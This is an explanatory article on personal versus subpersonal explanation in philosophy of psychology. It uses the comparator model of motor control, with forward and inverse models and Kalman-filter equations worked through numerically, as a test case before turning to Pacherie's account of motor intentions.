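# Subpersonal representations and levels of explanation: the comparator model of motor control as a test case

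## What is the difference between explaining a person and explaining the parts of a brain?

Philosophers of psychology distinguish two ways of explaining what people do. A personal-level explanation attributes beliefs, intentions, perceptions or abilities to a whole person. A subpersonal explanation cites the states or capacities of parts of a person, such as the motor system, the network of brain areas and nerves that controls movement. Everyday explanations of behaviour are nearly all personal-level. Explanations in cognitive neuroscience are mostly subpersonal, but much of their vocabulary comes from everyday talk about people. Researchers write, for example, that brain areas predict, compare, select and represent. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such descriptions are literally true and how they relate to a person's own reasons for acting.

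Motor control is a good test of the arguments. In the comparator model, an influential theory of how the brain controls movement, the motor system predicts how a movement will feel and computes the difference between that prediction and the sensations that arrive. Researchers have described the model's parts with equations and can disturb them in experiments, so claims about what those parts represent are easier to check than most.

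We can explain why a woman reaches for a cup by saying that she wants coffee and believes there is some in the cup. A neuroscientist might instead explain that her visual system locates the cup relative to her body, her motor system computes a trajectory for her hand and the muscle commands that will produce it, and other circuits adjust the commands if her arm drifts. She would not get her coffee without this computing, but she does not do it herself and could not say what torque her elbow needed.

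### Dennett's distinction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" and "sub-personal" in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). He contrasted "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" with "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". His main example was pain. According to Dennett, once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows where it hurts, and that this made her react, there is nothing more to say at the personal level (quoted at length in Hornsby, *Personal and Sub-personal*, 2000). Any further explanation has to describe nerves and brain events, and he thought such an explanation was no longer about pain. Similarly, "She wanted coffee" is a complete personal-level answer to why she moved her arm. An explanation of how the wanting moved her arm would describe muscles and neurons, and might not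 mention wanting at all.

Hornsby defends this early version of the distinction and emphasizes reasons. A personal-level explanation shows that what someone did made sense, given what she wanted and believed, whereas a neuron's firing is neither sensible nor foolish. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson argues instead that Dennett wanted to legitimize a practice psychologists had begun in the 1960s, that of ascribing mental capacities to parts of people. On her reading, both kinds of explanation are psychological. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), a conference abstract, finds support for both readings in Dennett's book, which seems right. He denied that we can still talk of pain when we turn to explaining the nervous system, yet he also held that a person's real reason for acting is the content of some information-processing event that causes the action. Defining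 subpersonal explanation by its subject matter, the parts of a person, is compatible with both readings and with rival views of how the two kinds of explanation relate.

### Horizontal and vertical explanation

Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, describes the difference as one of form. A horizontal explanation says why a particular event happened by citing earlier events, usually its causes. For example, a window broke because somebody threw a stone at it. A vertical explanation says why a thing has some feature or ability by citing its components, such as when we explain the way glass shatters by its molecular structure. The names come from how diagrams are usually drawn, with time running from left to right and parts below the wholes they compose.

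Personal explanations are horizontal on this account. They explain a single action by what led to it. The woman reached for the blue cup because she smelled coffee, wanted some, and remembered that she had filled it. A subpersonal explanation starts from the more general question of how she can reach accurately for a cup at all, wherever it stands. To answer it, psychologists use functional analysis, which breaks a complex capacity down into simpler ones. Her capacity to reach for things she sees might break down into capacities to locate the object, estimate where her hand is, choose a grip, compute a trajectory and correct errors. Locating the object breaks down further into registering where its image falls on the retina and combining that with the direction of the eyes. The analysis stops when ordinary biological or mechanical laws can explain the simplest capacities.

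Personal explanations are usually horizontal and subpersonal ones usually vertical, but there are exceptions. A neuroscientist who claims that activity in the woman's motor cortex set her arm moving is citing an earlier event to explain a later one. That explanation is horizontal, but it is also subpersonal because it concerns a part of her. Many claims about the motor system have this form. An account of how a capacity works does not establish such claims, which need evidence about causes.

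Drayson also insists that the distinction between personal and subpersonal is one between kinds of explanation, and that it leaves open what, if anything, those explanations refer to. Some philosophers treat subpersonal psychology as a way to find out where in the brain to look, and would drop it once the neurobiology is known. Others think the states it posits are real, and some of them identify a person's beliefs with such states. If they are right, a single state of the woman's brain could be part of both the personal and the subpersonal explanation of her reach.

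### Three other distinctions

David Marr, a British vision scientist, proposed in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational description covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic description covers which representations it uses and the steps it takes from input to output, and the implementational description covers how physical parts carry out those steps. For the reach, the computational task is to turn the positions of cup and hand into commands that bring the hand to the cup. One algorithm might subtract the hand's position from the cup's, with both measured from the eye, and only then work out joint angles. Another might use joint angles from the start and bring the hand to the same place. The implementational description would specify which neurons carry out the algorithm and how.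 All three descriptions concern the motor system, so all three are subpersonal. The goal mentioned at the computational level belongs to a task that a part of the woman performs, so it is different from her desire for coffee. A cash register, for example, can be described at all three levels although it has no desires.

The distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation also differs from the distinction between levels of size in a mechanism. The motor cortex contains circuits, the circuits contain neurons, and the neurons contain ion channels. A researcher who moves from circuits to channels goes down two levels of size, but both explanations are subpersonal. Hornsby's example is a mass of gas and its molecules. Physicists explain the pressure of the gas by the motion of its molecules. This explains a whole by its parts, but neither the gas nor a molecule is a person or acts for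 reasons. A subpersonal explanation also deals with parts, but it is subpersonal because they are parts of a person.

People most often confuse this distinction with the one between conscious and unconscious states. If the woman picks her brother's cup because of jealousy she has never admitted to herself, the jealousy is unconscious, but the explanation is still personal because it ascribes the jealousy to her and cites it as a cause of what she did. Drayson makes the same point about Freud, whose explanations were personal but cited unconscious beliefs and desires. A subpersonal theory can also include conscious states.

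Drayson finds the confusion in a discussion of vision that also applies to reaching for the cup. According to a well-known hypothesis, the ventral stream of visual processing leads to conscious perception, while the dorsal stream guides the hand. (Her paper swaps the two streams, but this doesn't affect her argument.) The philosopher Uriah Kriegel called the dorsal stream's representations subpersonal and the ventral stream's potentially personal. Drayson objects that both streams belong to one subpersonal theory. She thinks Kriegel had noticed a different distinction, which the philosopher Stephen Stich described in 1978, between states that correspond to beliefs and states that a person can neither report nor use in reasoning. Stich called the second kind subdoxastic. The motor system's estimate of elbow torque would be a clear example.

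The ambiguity of "subpersonal" can make an argument invalid. Drayson's example comes from José Bermúdez, writing about Jerry Fodor's theory that thinking is computation over inner symbols. Bermúdez described the theory as a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture, added that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious self-criticism, and concluded that the theory could not account for people's ability to evaluate their own thinking. This conclusion does not follow, because Fodor's architecture includes states that correspond to beliefs, and only subdoxastic states are cut off in this way.

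### Representation, content and vehicle

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. For a simple model, consider a car's fuel gauge. When the needle points to the middle of the dial, it represents the tank as half full. The representation's content is that the tank is half full, and its vehicle is the physical state that carries this content, the needle's position. Content and vehicle can vary separately. A digital display carries the same content with a different vehicle, and a needle in the same position on the temperature dial carries different content. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle may point to the middle when the tank is empty, in which case the gauge misrepresents the fuel level.

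In the woman's case, the vehicle might be a pattern of firing in her motor system, and its content might be that the cup is thirty centimetres in front of her. If she puts on prism glasses, which shift everything she sees to the right, her first reach will tend to land to the right of the cup. One natural description is that a state of her motor system misrepresented where the cup was.

That description implies that the firing pattern does more than carry information. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, point out that people can derive information from the rings of a tree trunk, though nobody has encoded any there. A ring also cannot be wrong about the weather in the year it grew, whereas the gauge can be wrong about the fuel, but only because people built it and read it as a fuel gauge. Nobody reads the woman's motor cortex to find out where the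 cup is when she reaches for it. If its states have content, something other than a designer or a reader must supply it, and philosophers have proposed several competing tests for when a state has content.

### The mereological fallacy

In 2003, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that their colleagues constantly commit what they called the mereological fallacy, which is to ascribe to a part something that only the whole can have. A review of their book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, lists scientists they accuse of this: Francis Crick for writing that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions, and Marr that it represents information. Bennett and Hacker hold that such statements are meaningless rather than false, and that no experiment could therefore bear on them.

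Bennett and Hacker point out that a clock keeps time but the parts of its movement do not, and that an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. Their argument concerns what justifies using a psychological word. A small child who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes over to look for it shows that she thinks the cat is there. A part of her brain cannot walk over, look under things or appear puzzled when there is no cat, so Bennett and Hacker conclude that it cannot meet any of the criteria for believing something, even in a rudimentary way.

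Dennett replied in 2007 that the matter is partly empirical. Researchers were surprised to discover that parts of the brain engage in processes very like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions, and he thought the likeness close enough "to warrant stretching ordinary usage to cover it". He ascribed beliefs to brain parts only in a weak sense. A young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she grasps what doctors are, and part of a brain can similarly sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Drayson observes that Ludwig Wittgenstein, on whose remarks the objection rests, had himself allowed psychological words for whatever behaves like a human being.

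Bennett and Hacker replied that if parts of the brain only "sort of" believe things, then the resulting theory only "sort of" explains, and that nobody has said which inferences it permits. It is unclear, for example, whether a brain part that "sort of" believes something has a reason to act.

That demand is fair, and neuroscientists may have no good answer for some of their uses of psychological words. They have a better answer in motor control. Bennett and Hacker say they do not object to scientists introducing new concepts. A modeller can define a prediction as a signal that a circuit computes from the body's present state and the current motor command, and that approximates the body's state a moment later. "The cerebellum predicts the position of the hand" then has a meaning, and experiments can show whether it is true. But the definition does not justify the conclusions that would follow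 if a person made a prediction, for instance that she expects something, could be surprised, or has a reason to move. The objection is a useful warning against drawing those conclusions without argument, but it does not show that subpersonal psychology is nonsense.

### The regress of inner agents

Even if it makes sense to describe a part of the brain in psychological terms, the description may explain nothing. Suppose someone explained the woman's reach by saying that a small pilot in her head sees the cup and steers the arm. The pilot would need its own eyes and motor system, and presumably a smaller pilot to steer it. Philosophers call such a figure a homunculus. Gilbert Ryle raised the general worry in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that if every intelligent act needs a further intelligent act behind it, the explanation never ends. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner distrusted inner psychological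 states for much the same reason.

In 1961 the psychologist Fred Attneave showed how to avoid this problem, and Dennett and the philosopher William Lycan developed his solution. A homunculus is useless if it has the very capacity that the theorist set out to explain, but a team of agents can explain that capacity if they are, in Lycan's phrase, "individually more specialized and less talented". Dennett described how artificial intelligence researchers of the 1970s worked. They began with a problem such as getting a computer to understand questions in English, split it into smaller ones such as recognising that a sentence is a question, and kept splitting until the remaining tasks were plainly mechanical.

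In the comparator model, comparing two signals amounts to subtraction. If one signal excites a cell and another inhibits it, the cell's firing rate will, within limits, follow the difference between them. The comparator is a convenient illustration because comparing sounds like something only a thinking being could do, yet here nothing has to judge whether the signals match.

Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, does not accept this way out, arguing that neuroscientists who "decode" an animal's nerve signals in the laboratory are standing in for an observer inside the brain whom their theories still require. The objection is strong against any theory that stops at the decoding. An experimenter may be able to read the position of the cup from recordings of a woman's neurons even if nothing in her brain uses those signals to find the cup. The objection is weaker where the next stage is a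 mechanism that subtracts one signal from another and passes on the result. Attneave's argument shows only that a regress can be avoided, and each model still has to avoid it by carrying the analysis down to mechanical steps. A diagram of the motor system with a box labelled "select goal", and no account of how the selecting works, still relies on an inner agent to do the selecting.

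## How does the comparator model of motor control work?

The comparator model is a solution to the engineering problem of controlling an arm accurately when information about its position arrives late and contains errors. The simplest method is feedback control. A controller, which is whatever sends commands to the muscles, computes the difference between where the hand is and where it should be, sends a command that reduces the difference, and repeats this until no difference remains. A thermostat controls room temperature in much the same way.

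Delayed feedback matters more when moving an arm than when heating a room, because an arm moves much faster than a room warms up. *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control* (Franklin and Wolpert, 2011) puts the delay in sensory feedback at around 100 milliseconds, and somewhat longer for vision than for proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. A signal from the motor cortex also needs about 16 milliseconds to reach the arm muscles, which can take another 25 to build up force. If a hand is moving at 50 cm per second, feedback delayed by 100 milliseconds places it 5 cm behind its real position.

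The controller will therefore correct errors that no longer exist, and if it relies on late feedback alone, it has to move the hand slowly to keep the movement stable. Suppose the hand has to move 10 cm, the controller makes one correction every 100 milliseconds, and feedback is exactly 100 milliseconds old. If each correction covers the whole apparent distance to the target, the first one puts the hand on the target. But the next feedback still shows the hand at the start, so the controller moves it another 10 cm. It later moves the hand all the way back to the start and then out again, and the hand never settles. Stronger corrections make the swings grow. If each correction covers only a quarter of the apparent distance, the hand does settle, but after half a second it has moved only 8.9 cm.

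Noise makes this worse. Sensory signals vary at random even when the hand is still, and the force that a given command produces also varies at random. According to Franklin and Wolpert, the variation in force increases with the strength of the command, which is one reason fast movements are less accurate than slow ones. Some movements are also too short for feedback to guide them. A saccade, the quick jump of the eyes from one point to another, can be over before any sensory information about it arrives.

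The alternative is feedforward control, in which the controller works out all the commands in advance and sends them without waiting for feedback. This is fast, but errors go uncorrected until the end of the movement. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, describes a long controversy between researchers who thought that fast reaches worked this way and others who thought that feedback guided them throughout. The comparator model combines the two methods and adds a prediction of where the arm is now.

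### From Helmholtz to the 1990s

The idea that the brain uses its own commands as a source of information is much older than the comparator model. In the nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz asked how people can tell where an object is when their eyes keep moving. He proposed that the brain works out the direction of the eyes from the commands it sends to the eye muscles, rather than from sensations in the eye socket. As Allen and Friston (2016) recount in *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, he tested this by pressing on his eyelid, which made the scene appear to move. An ordinary eye movement also shifts the image, but the world seems to stay still. His finger had moved the eye without any command to the eye muscles, so nothing offset the shift.

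In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt in Germany and Roger Sperry in the United States independently generalized this idea. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt distinguished reafference, the sensory input produced by an animal's own movement, from exafference, the input caused by changes in the world. They suggested that the nervous system keeps a copy of the outgoing command, the efference copy, and uses it to cancel the reafference, leaving the exafference. Sperry called a signal of this kind corollary discharge. Many authors now treat the two terms as equivalent, while others reserve "corollary discharge" for the sensory prediction derived from the efference copy.

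In 1978, the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg suggested that a mechanism similar to the one for movement might accompany thinking, and that its failure might explain some symptoms of schizophrenia. The British psychologist Christopher Frith developed this suggestion from the late 1980s.

Engineers had been using predictions to control machines for decades, and in the 1980s and 1990s Mitsuo Kawato, Chris Miall, Daniel Wolpert and others applied their methods to arm and eye movements. *Internal models in the cerebellum* (Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, 1998) reviewed the evidence that the brain contains two kinds of internal model, inverse and forward. An internal model in this sense is a brain process that mimics how commands and body movements are related.

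### The loop in order

The loop begins with a desired state. For the woman who reaches for her coffee, this might be a state in which her hand is at the cup and has stopped moving. The model takes the goal as given and doesn't explain why she wants the coffee or how she chose that cup.

An inverse model then computes a motor command from the desired state and an estimate of the arm's current state. It is called "inverse" because the arm turns commands into movements, while the model works from the required movement to a command that would produce it. Grush points out that when a good controller is connected to the body it controls, the body's output matches the goal state given to the controller. The human body has over 200 joints and some 600 muscles, so many different commands would bring the woman's hand to the cup, and the inverse model has to produce one of them.

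The motor command goes to the muscles, and its efference copy goes to a forward model. The forward model uses the copy and the estimate of the arm's current state to predict the arm's next state. It needs both because the same command moves a bent arm and a straight arm differently. It can also predict the sensations the next state will produce, such as what the woman will see and what her muscle receptors will signal. Wolpert and colleagues treat these predictions as two stages, with a forward dynamic model for the state and a forward output model for the sensations.

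As the arm moves, feedback from the eyes, skin and muscles arrives about a tenth of a second late. The motor system combines this feedback with the prediction to update its state estimate. The inverse model uses the new estimate to compute the next command, and the loop continues until the hand reaches the cup. An accurate forward model solves the problem in the earlier example by providing the hand's present position, so the controller can correct the whole remaining distance in one step without overshooting.

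Because the feedback is late, comparing it with the latest prediction would produce a false error. If the woman's hand is at 15 cm and moving at 50 cm per second, feedback places it at 10 cm, giving an error of 5 cm although nothing has gone wrong. A solution from engineering, the Smith predictor, uses a model of the delay to hold back the sensory prediction until the matching feedback arrives, while the controller goes on using the current prediction. Wolpert and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, works this way.

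Both forward and inverse models have to be learned, and relearned as limbs grow and muscles strengthen or tire. A forward model can be corrected using the difference between the predicted and actual results of a movement. An inverse model is harder to train. If the woman's hand lands to the left of the cup, the error is a distance in space, but correcting the inverse model requires an error in the motor command. The motor system can't compare its command with the correct one, because if it already had the correct command, it would have nothing to learn. Kawato's solution was to have a cruder feedback controller turn the spatial error into a corrective command, which then serves as the training signal. Since forward models are easier to train, we would expect people to learn them first. *Predict and control* (Jones, 2003) reports an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people manipulated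 an object and, at least under some conditions, learned to predict the consequences of their actions before they learned to control them. This would be hard to explain if a single process handled both prediction and control.

### Prediction and correction in equations

The review *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* gives the forward model's prediction in its standard form:

x̂(t+1 | t) = A x̂(t | t) + B u(t)

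In words, the next state equals A times the present state plus B times the command. The symbols have the following meanings:

- x̂ is the estimated state of the arm, a list of numbers such as the position and velocity of the hand. The hat distinguishes the estimate from the true state, x.
- t is the present moment and t+1 is the next step. The term after the bar gives the time of the latest feedback used, so x̂(t+1 | t) is an estimate for t+1 made before any feedback about t+1 has arrived.
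- u(t) is the motor command, which the forward model receives as an efference copy.
- A is a matrix (a table of numbers) that specifies how the state would change without any command.
- B is a matrix that specifies how a command changes the state.

Suppose the hand is at 4 cm and moving at 50 cm per second, and each step lasts 10 milliseconds. Multiplying the state by A adds the half centimetre covered in that time to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. If the command u speeds the hand up by 3 cm per second, B times u adds 3 to the velocity. The predicted state is therefore a position of 4.5 cm and a velocity of 53 cm per second. A and B belong to the forward model and only approximate how the real arm behaves. If the woman picks up a heavy bag, the same command will speed her hand up by less than 3 cm per second, and the prediction will be wrong until B changes.

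Small errors of this kind add up, so a forward model that ran by itself would drift away from the real arm. Feedback corrects it:

x̂(t+1 | t+1) = x̂(t+1 | t) + K [ y(t+1) − H x̂(t+1 | t) ]

Here y is the actual sensory feedback. H is a matrix that converts a state into the sensory signals it should produce, so H times the predicted state is the predicted feedback. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between actual and predicted feedback. K is the gain, which determines how much of that error goes into the new estimate. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the method of choosing K that makes the estimate as accurate as possible.

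For a single quantity that the senses measure directly, H is 1 and the gain is easy to calculate. It depends on two variances. A variance is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, so a larger variance means a less reliable estimate. Suppose the forward model places the hand at 10 cm with a variance of 1, and the senses place it at 12 cm with a variance of 3. The gain is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the two variances:

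K = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

The prediction error is 2 cm. The filter adds a quarter of this, 0.5 cm, to the prediction, so the new estimate is 10.5 cm. The variance of the new estimate is (1 − 0.25) × 1 = 0.75, which is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the sensory measurement. The measurement improved the estimate despite being unreliable, because the filter gave it little weight. If the two variances were swapped, the gain would be 0.75 and the estimate would be 11.5 cm.

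Grush uses the extreme values of the gain to show how the Kalman filter relates to simpler methods. With a gain of 1, the state estimate depends entirely on the feedback, and the system becomes an ordinary feedback controller. With a gain of 0, the estimate depends only on the forward model and the efference copies.

The Kalman filter is optimal for linear systems, in which the effect of two commands given together is the sum of their separate effects. Arms are not linear, since a muscle's force depends on its length and on how fast it is shortening. The equations are therefore best taken as a simplified description of a strategy of weighting prediction and feedback by their reliability. Some evidence suggests that people use this strategy. In a 1995 experiment that Franklin and Wolpert describe, people reached without seeing their hand, sometimes while a device pushed on it, and then reported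 where it had ended up. Both the average errors and their spread fitted a process similar to a Kalman filter. This supports the idea that people weight prediction and feedback by reliability, but other mechanisms could produce roughly the same weighting.

### The three comparisons

In *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000) combined these elements in a framework that later authors have redrawn many times. It contains three comparators, and Swiney and Sousa (2014) explain the purpose of each in *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*.

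One comparator computes the difference between the desired state and the estimated current state. If the woman's hand is 30 cm from the cup, the inverse model uses this difference to compute the next command, which has to remove it. This is ordinary feedback control, except that the estimate does not have to come from feedback alone.

Another comparator computes the difference between the desired state and the predicted state. If the forward model predicts that the present command will take the hand 3 cm to the left of the cup, the motor system can change the command without waiting for the hand to miss. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, place this comparison before the movement. The comparison can also help during a movement, because each new command leads to a new prediction.

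The remaining comparator computes the difference between the predicted and the actual sensory feedback, which it can do only once the movement has begun. This difference corrects the state estimate, as in the second equation, and trains the forward model. It also helps to distinguish sensations the woman has caused herself from those with another cause. If her hand brushes against a jug she had not noticed, the forward model will not have predicted the contact, and the mismatch shows that something outside her has affected the hand. Feedback that matches the prediction can be cancelled or weakened, which is the usual explanation of why people cannot tickle themselves.

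The framework of Frith and colleagues has three comparators, but other versions of the model use fewer. The Smith predictor that Wolpert and colleagues describe needs only two subtractions, one between the desired and estimated states and one between the actual and predicted feedback. Its state estimate already comes from a forward model, so comparing that estimate with the desired state serves the function of two of Frith and colleagues' comparators.

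Authors also differ about what the prediction is compared with. Swiney and Sousa say it is compared with incoming sensory information. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes a comparison between the predicted and actual states of the system, and Allen and Friston describe one between predicted and estimated states. These comparisons can give different results. In the worked example, the prediction differs from the feedback by 2 cm but from the state estimate by only 0.5 cm, because the estimate is partly made from the prediction. An experimenter studying how large a mismatch must be to affect behaviour needs to specify which difference she means.

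### Which parts have a place in the brain?

Parts of the model are so far only mathematical posits, quantities the theory needs to work. Nobody has found the matrices A and B or the gain K in the brain, and each may not correspond to a single structure. The strengths of thousands of connections between neurons could together have the same effect as a matrix. Franklin and Wolpert wrote in 2011 that rather little was known about how the brain carries out these computations, and hoped that neurophysiologists would find out which circuits do which job.

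The equations also don't specify which mechanism makes the predictions. Grush describes two possibilities. A forward model could store many past commands and their results, then look up the case closest to the present one. Or it could have parts that correspond to features of the arm. For instance, one group of neurons could track the elbow's angle through its firing rate and another the arm's inertia, with the groups connected so that they affect each other as the real quantities do. Both mechanisms could produce the same predictions, but only the second contains something like a working model of the arm.

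The cerebellum is the best-supported proposed location for forward models. In 2007, Miall and colleagues used a magnetic pulse to briefly disrupt activity in the cerebellum just before people had to interrupt a slow arm movement to reach for a target. The errors in their reaches suggested that they had planned the movement from where their hand had been 140 milliseconds earlier, roughly as expected if they had lost the prediction and had to rely on feedback. Recordings from Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellar cortex, also fit the proposal. Their firing predicted how the arm would move 100 to 200 milliseconds later, but did not predict muscle activity. Researchers remain cautious. For example, *Vision Fine‐Tunes Predictions of Bimanual Self‐Touch* (Cemeljic and Kilteni, 2026) says only that the cerebellum "likely" implements the forward model.

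The cerebellum may also contain inverse models. Wolpert and colleagues review recordings from monkeys whose eyes were following a moving scene. In one small region of the cerebellum, the firing of most of the neurons studied could be reconstructed from the eye's position, velocity and acceleration 10 milliseconds later, as expected if these cells help to produce the command. Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge that this direct evidence covers only that region and one type of eye movement. They generalize to the rest of the cerebellum because its circuitry is much the same throughout. This similarity is a reason to look for inverse models elsewhere in the cerebellum, but does not show that they are there.

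Other parts of the loop have less certain locations. Several researchers have proposed that the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, helps estimate the state of the body. In *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, Frith and colleagues placed current and predicted states in the parietal cortex and intended actions in the prefrontal and premotor cortex, further forward. For eye movements, the efference copy may travel from the superior colliculus in the midbrain through the thalamus to the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps control saccades. The vestibular nuclei, which process signals about balance and head movement, are a plausible site for a comparator, because when an animal turns its own head, a prediction of the resulting signal is subtracted there. But finding subtraction in one pathway does not show that the brain makes all three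 comparisons that Frith and colleagues describe.

As Franklin and Wolpert acknowledge, forward models are hard to confirm because researchers cannot measure their output directly. A prediction affects how the arm moves but is not itself a movement, so they have to infer it from behaviour. In one study, people followed their own moving hand with their eyes, and their saccades tended to land where the hand would be 196 milliseconds later. Something in the brain must have been anticipating the hand's position, but the result does not show how.

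The desired state is probably the easiest part to do without. In optimal feedback control, a theory that Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan introduced in 2002, the controller chooses commands that keep a combined measure of target error and effort low, rather than following a desired state from moment to moment. Haar and Donchin credit this theory with uniting earlier ideas about the functions of different motor areas. The controller still needs a state estimate that combines prediction with feedback, but it corrects only the errors that matter for the task. In an experiment by Jörn Diedrichsen, people reached with both arms while a device pushed one of them off course. Only the pushed arm made a correction when each hand had its own target, but both arms did when the hands together controlled a single cursor shown at the midpoint between them. A controller that returned each arm to its own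 planned path would not have adjusted the other arm. Active inference, a more radical theory, drops motor commands as well as desired states.

### Control and experience

The model as described so far explains how an arm gets to a cup despite late and noisy feedback, but not what it is like to move. An engineer could build the same loop into a robot without supposing that the robot feels anything. Frith and his colleagues also used the model to account for patients who feel that someone else is controlling their movements. Other researchers later used it to explain the ordinary sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own movement and its effects.

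This second use needs assumptions that are not part of the theory of control. *Beyond the "urge to move"* identifies two: that awareness of action arises from specific processes of motor control, and that experimental methods for studying those processes can also be used to study awareness. Blakemore and colleagues made more detailed proposals, which they described as speculation, that people are aware of their goals and the predicted results of their movements, but not of their motor commands or the small adjustments they make while moving.

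There is good evidence that the adjustments can happen without awareness. Blakemore and colleagues cite an experiment by Umberto Castiello and others in which a target unexpectedly jumped while people were reaching for it. The participants became aware of the jump more than 200 milliseconds after their hands had begun to correct for it. A theory of control only has to explain the correction, while a theory of experience also has to explain why awareness came so late and why people never become aware of some corrections.

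Either theory can also be wrong without the other being wrong. Swiney and Sousa accept the comparator model for bodily movement but reject the usual way of extending it to inner speech, the silent talking in one's head. On the usual view, the motor system predicts inner speech and weakens it, as it does the sound of one's own voice. They argue that inner speech is derived from the prediction, so the prediction cannot also weaken it. If they are right, explanations of why some patients hear voices will have to change, but the explanation of how the woman's hand reaches her cup can stay the same.

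## What is a motor intention, and how is it related to an ordinary intention?

The comparator model takes a desired state as given, such as the woman's hand being at the cup. The obvious source of that state is her intention to drink some coffee, but this intention leaves open nearly everything about the movement, including her grip and the speed and path of her hand.

Philosophers had already divided intentions into those about the future and those that accompany an action. In work published up to 2008, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie added a third kind to account for the missing detail. She borrowed the idea of a motor representation from neuroscience. This is a state of the motor system that specifies an outcome or movement in the detail needed to carry it out. She called such a state a motor intention when its role is to start and guide a movement. The motor representations people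 form when they watch someone else move or imagine moving are not motor intentions.

### Pacherie's three levels

Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) restate and update the model in *Intentions*. Suppose the woman decides at breakfast to have coffee with her brother at four. This is a distal intention. Its content is conceptual and often only a description, since she may not yet know which cup she will use. It settles what she will do at four, prompts her to plan (she may need to buy milk), and ought to be consistent with her beliefs and her other plans. It remains in force while she acts. If her doctor phones at five past four and tells her to avoid caffeine, the conflict between her plan and her reasons arises at the level of the distal intention.

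At four o'clock she sees a blue cup on the table and decides to start. She now has a proximal intention, which combines her plan with what she perceives and what she remembers of her own abilities. Its content is closer to "pick up that cup now". It lasts as long as the action does, and its function is to keep the action on course in the situation as she sees it, at roughly the pace of conscious thought. If her brother puts the sugar bowl in the way, she can decide to reach around it.

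The motor intention specifies the immediate goal and the movements that will achieve it, in a form that the motor system can use. It works automatically, over fractions of a second, and makes the movement smooth and precise. Its content also depends on what the movement is for. For example, people grasp the same cup differently if they are going to drink from it than if they are going to turn it upside down.

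According to Mylopoulos and Pacherie, a proximal intention biases the content of a motor intention but does not determine it. Much of the rest of the content depends on the size, shape and position of the cup, and on what the person knows about it. The two authors describe an experiment by McIntosh and Lashley with two familiar British brands of matchbox, one 25% larger than the other. The experimenters made replicas of each brand in the other's size. People opened their hands wider for a shrunken replica of the large brand than for a real box of the small brand, although the two were the same size. Their knowledge of the brand affected a detail of the movement that people don't normally think about.

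### Do motor representations specify outcomes?

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that some motor representations specify outcomes, such as grasping an object. If motor representations specified only joint angles and muscle forces, there would be little reason to call any of them intentions. Researchers can test whether they specify outcomes by varying the movement while keeping the outcome the same, or vice versa.

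One of the experiments they cite is by Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues, who in 1988 recorded from neurons in a premotor area of macaque monkeys as the animals grasped objects with the hand or the mouth. As Brozzo summarizes them in *Motor Intentions*, the results fall into a rough hierarchy. Some neurons fired only for one type of grip, such as a precision grip. Others fired for any grasp with the hand, and still others fired whether the monkey used its hand or its mouth. Closing the jaw and closing the fingers involve different joints and muscles, so neurons that fire for both are not simply tracking one of these movements. In both cases, the monkey takes hold of something.

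This shows that the firing carries information about outcomes. Butterfill and Sinigaglia accept that, for the firing to represent outcomes, this information must also guide processing. They argue that planning and prediction would both be easier with information about outcomes than with information about joint movements alone. How someone should grip a heavy frying pan depends on whether she will carry it or empty it, and predicting every joint of the hand separately is very demanding because the hand has over 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). This is a good reason to expect the motor system to use information about outcomes, but an experiment in which changing the neurons' firing changed the action would be stronger evidence. Philosophers also disagree about whether guiding behaviour in this way is enough to make a state a representation.

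### The interface problem

If intentions and motor representations both specify outcomes, something has to make those outcomes match. When the woman intends to pick up the blue cup, it is no accident that her motor system prepares to grasp that cup and not the jug beside it. Outcomes can match without being identical. Grasping the cup matches drinking the coffee because it is normally a step towards drinking it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia use the term "interface problem" for the question of how such matches come about. This problem concerns two states involved in one action, whereas Bermúdez's explanatory interface problem is about how personal-level and subpersonal explanations are related.

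The match is hard to explain because the two states seem to have different formats. A map and written directions can represent the same route in different formats. Intentions seem to be propositional, like the written directions. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having chosen the bridges, and it is hard to see how a plan for muscles and joints could leave that choice open.

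Most of the evidence that motor representations have their own format concerns imagined movement. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they seem to imagine moving their own hand, and they are less accurate if the pictured hand is in a position that would be awkward to adopt. Comparable tasks with rotated letters show no such effect. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, performed no differently on hands and letters. These results distinguish motor from visual representations. To distinguish motor representations from intentions, Butterfill and Sinigaglia rely on the observation that people can easily think about having much longer arms, but cannot imagine, in the way that feels like acting, reaching something far beyond their grasp. The inference is plausible but indirect, since it goes from how people perform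 to how their brains encode things.

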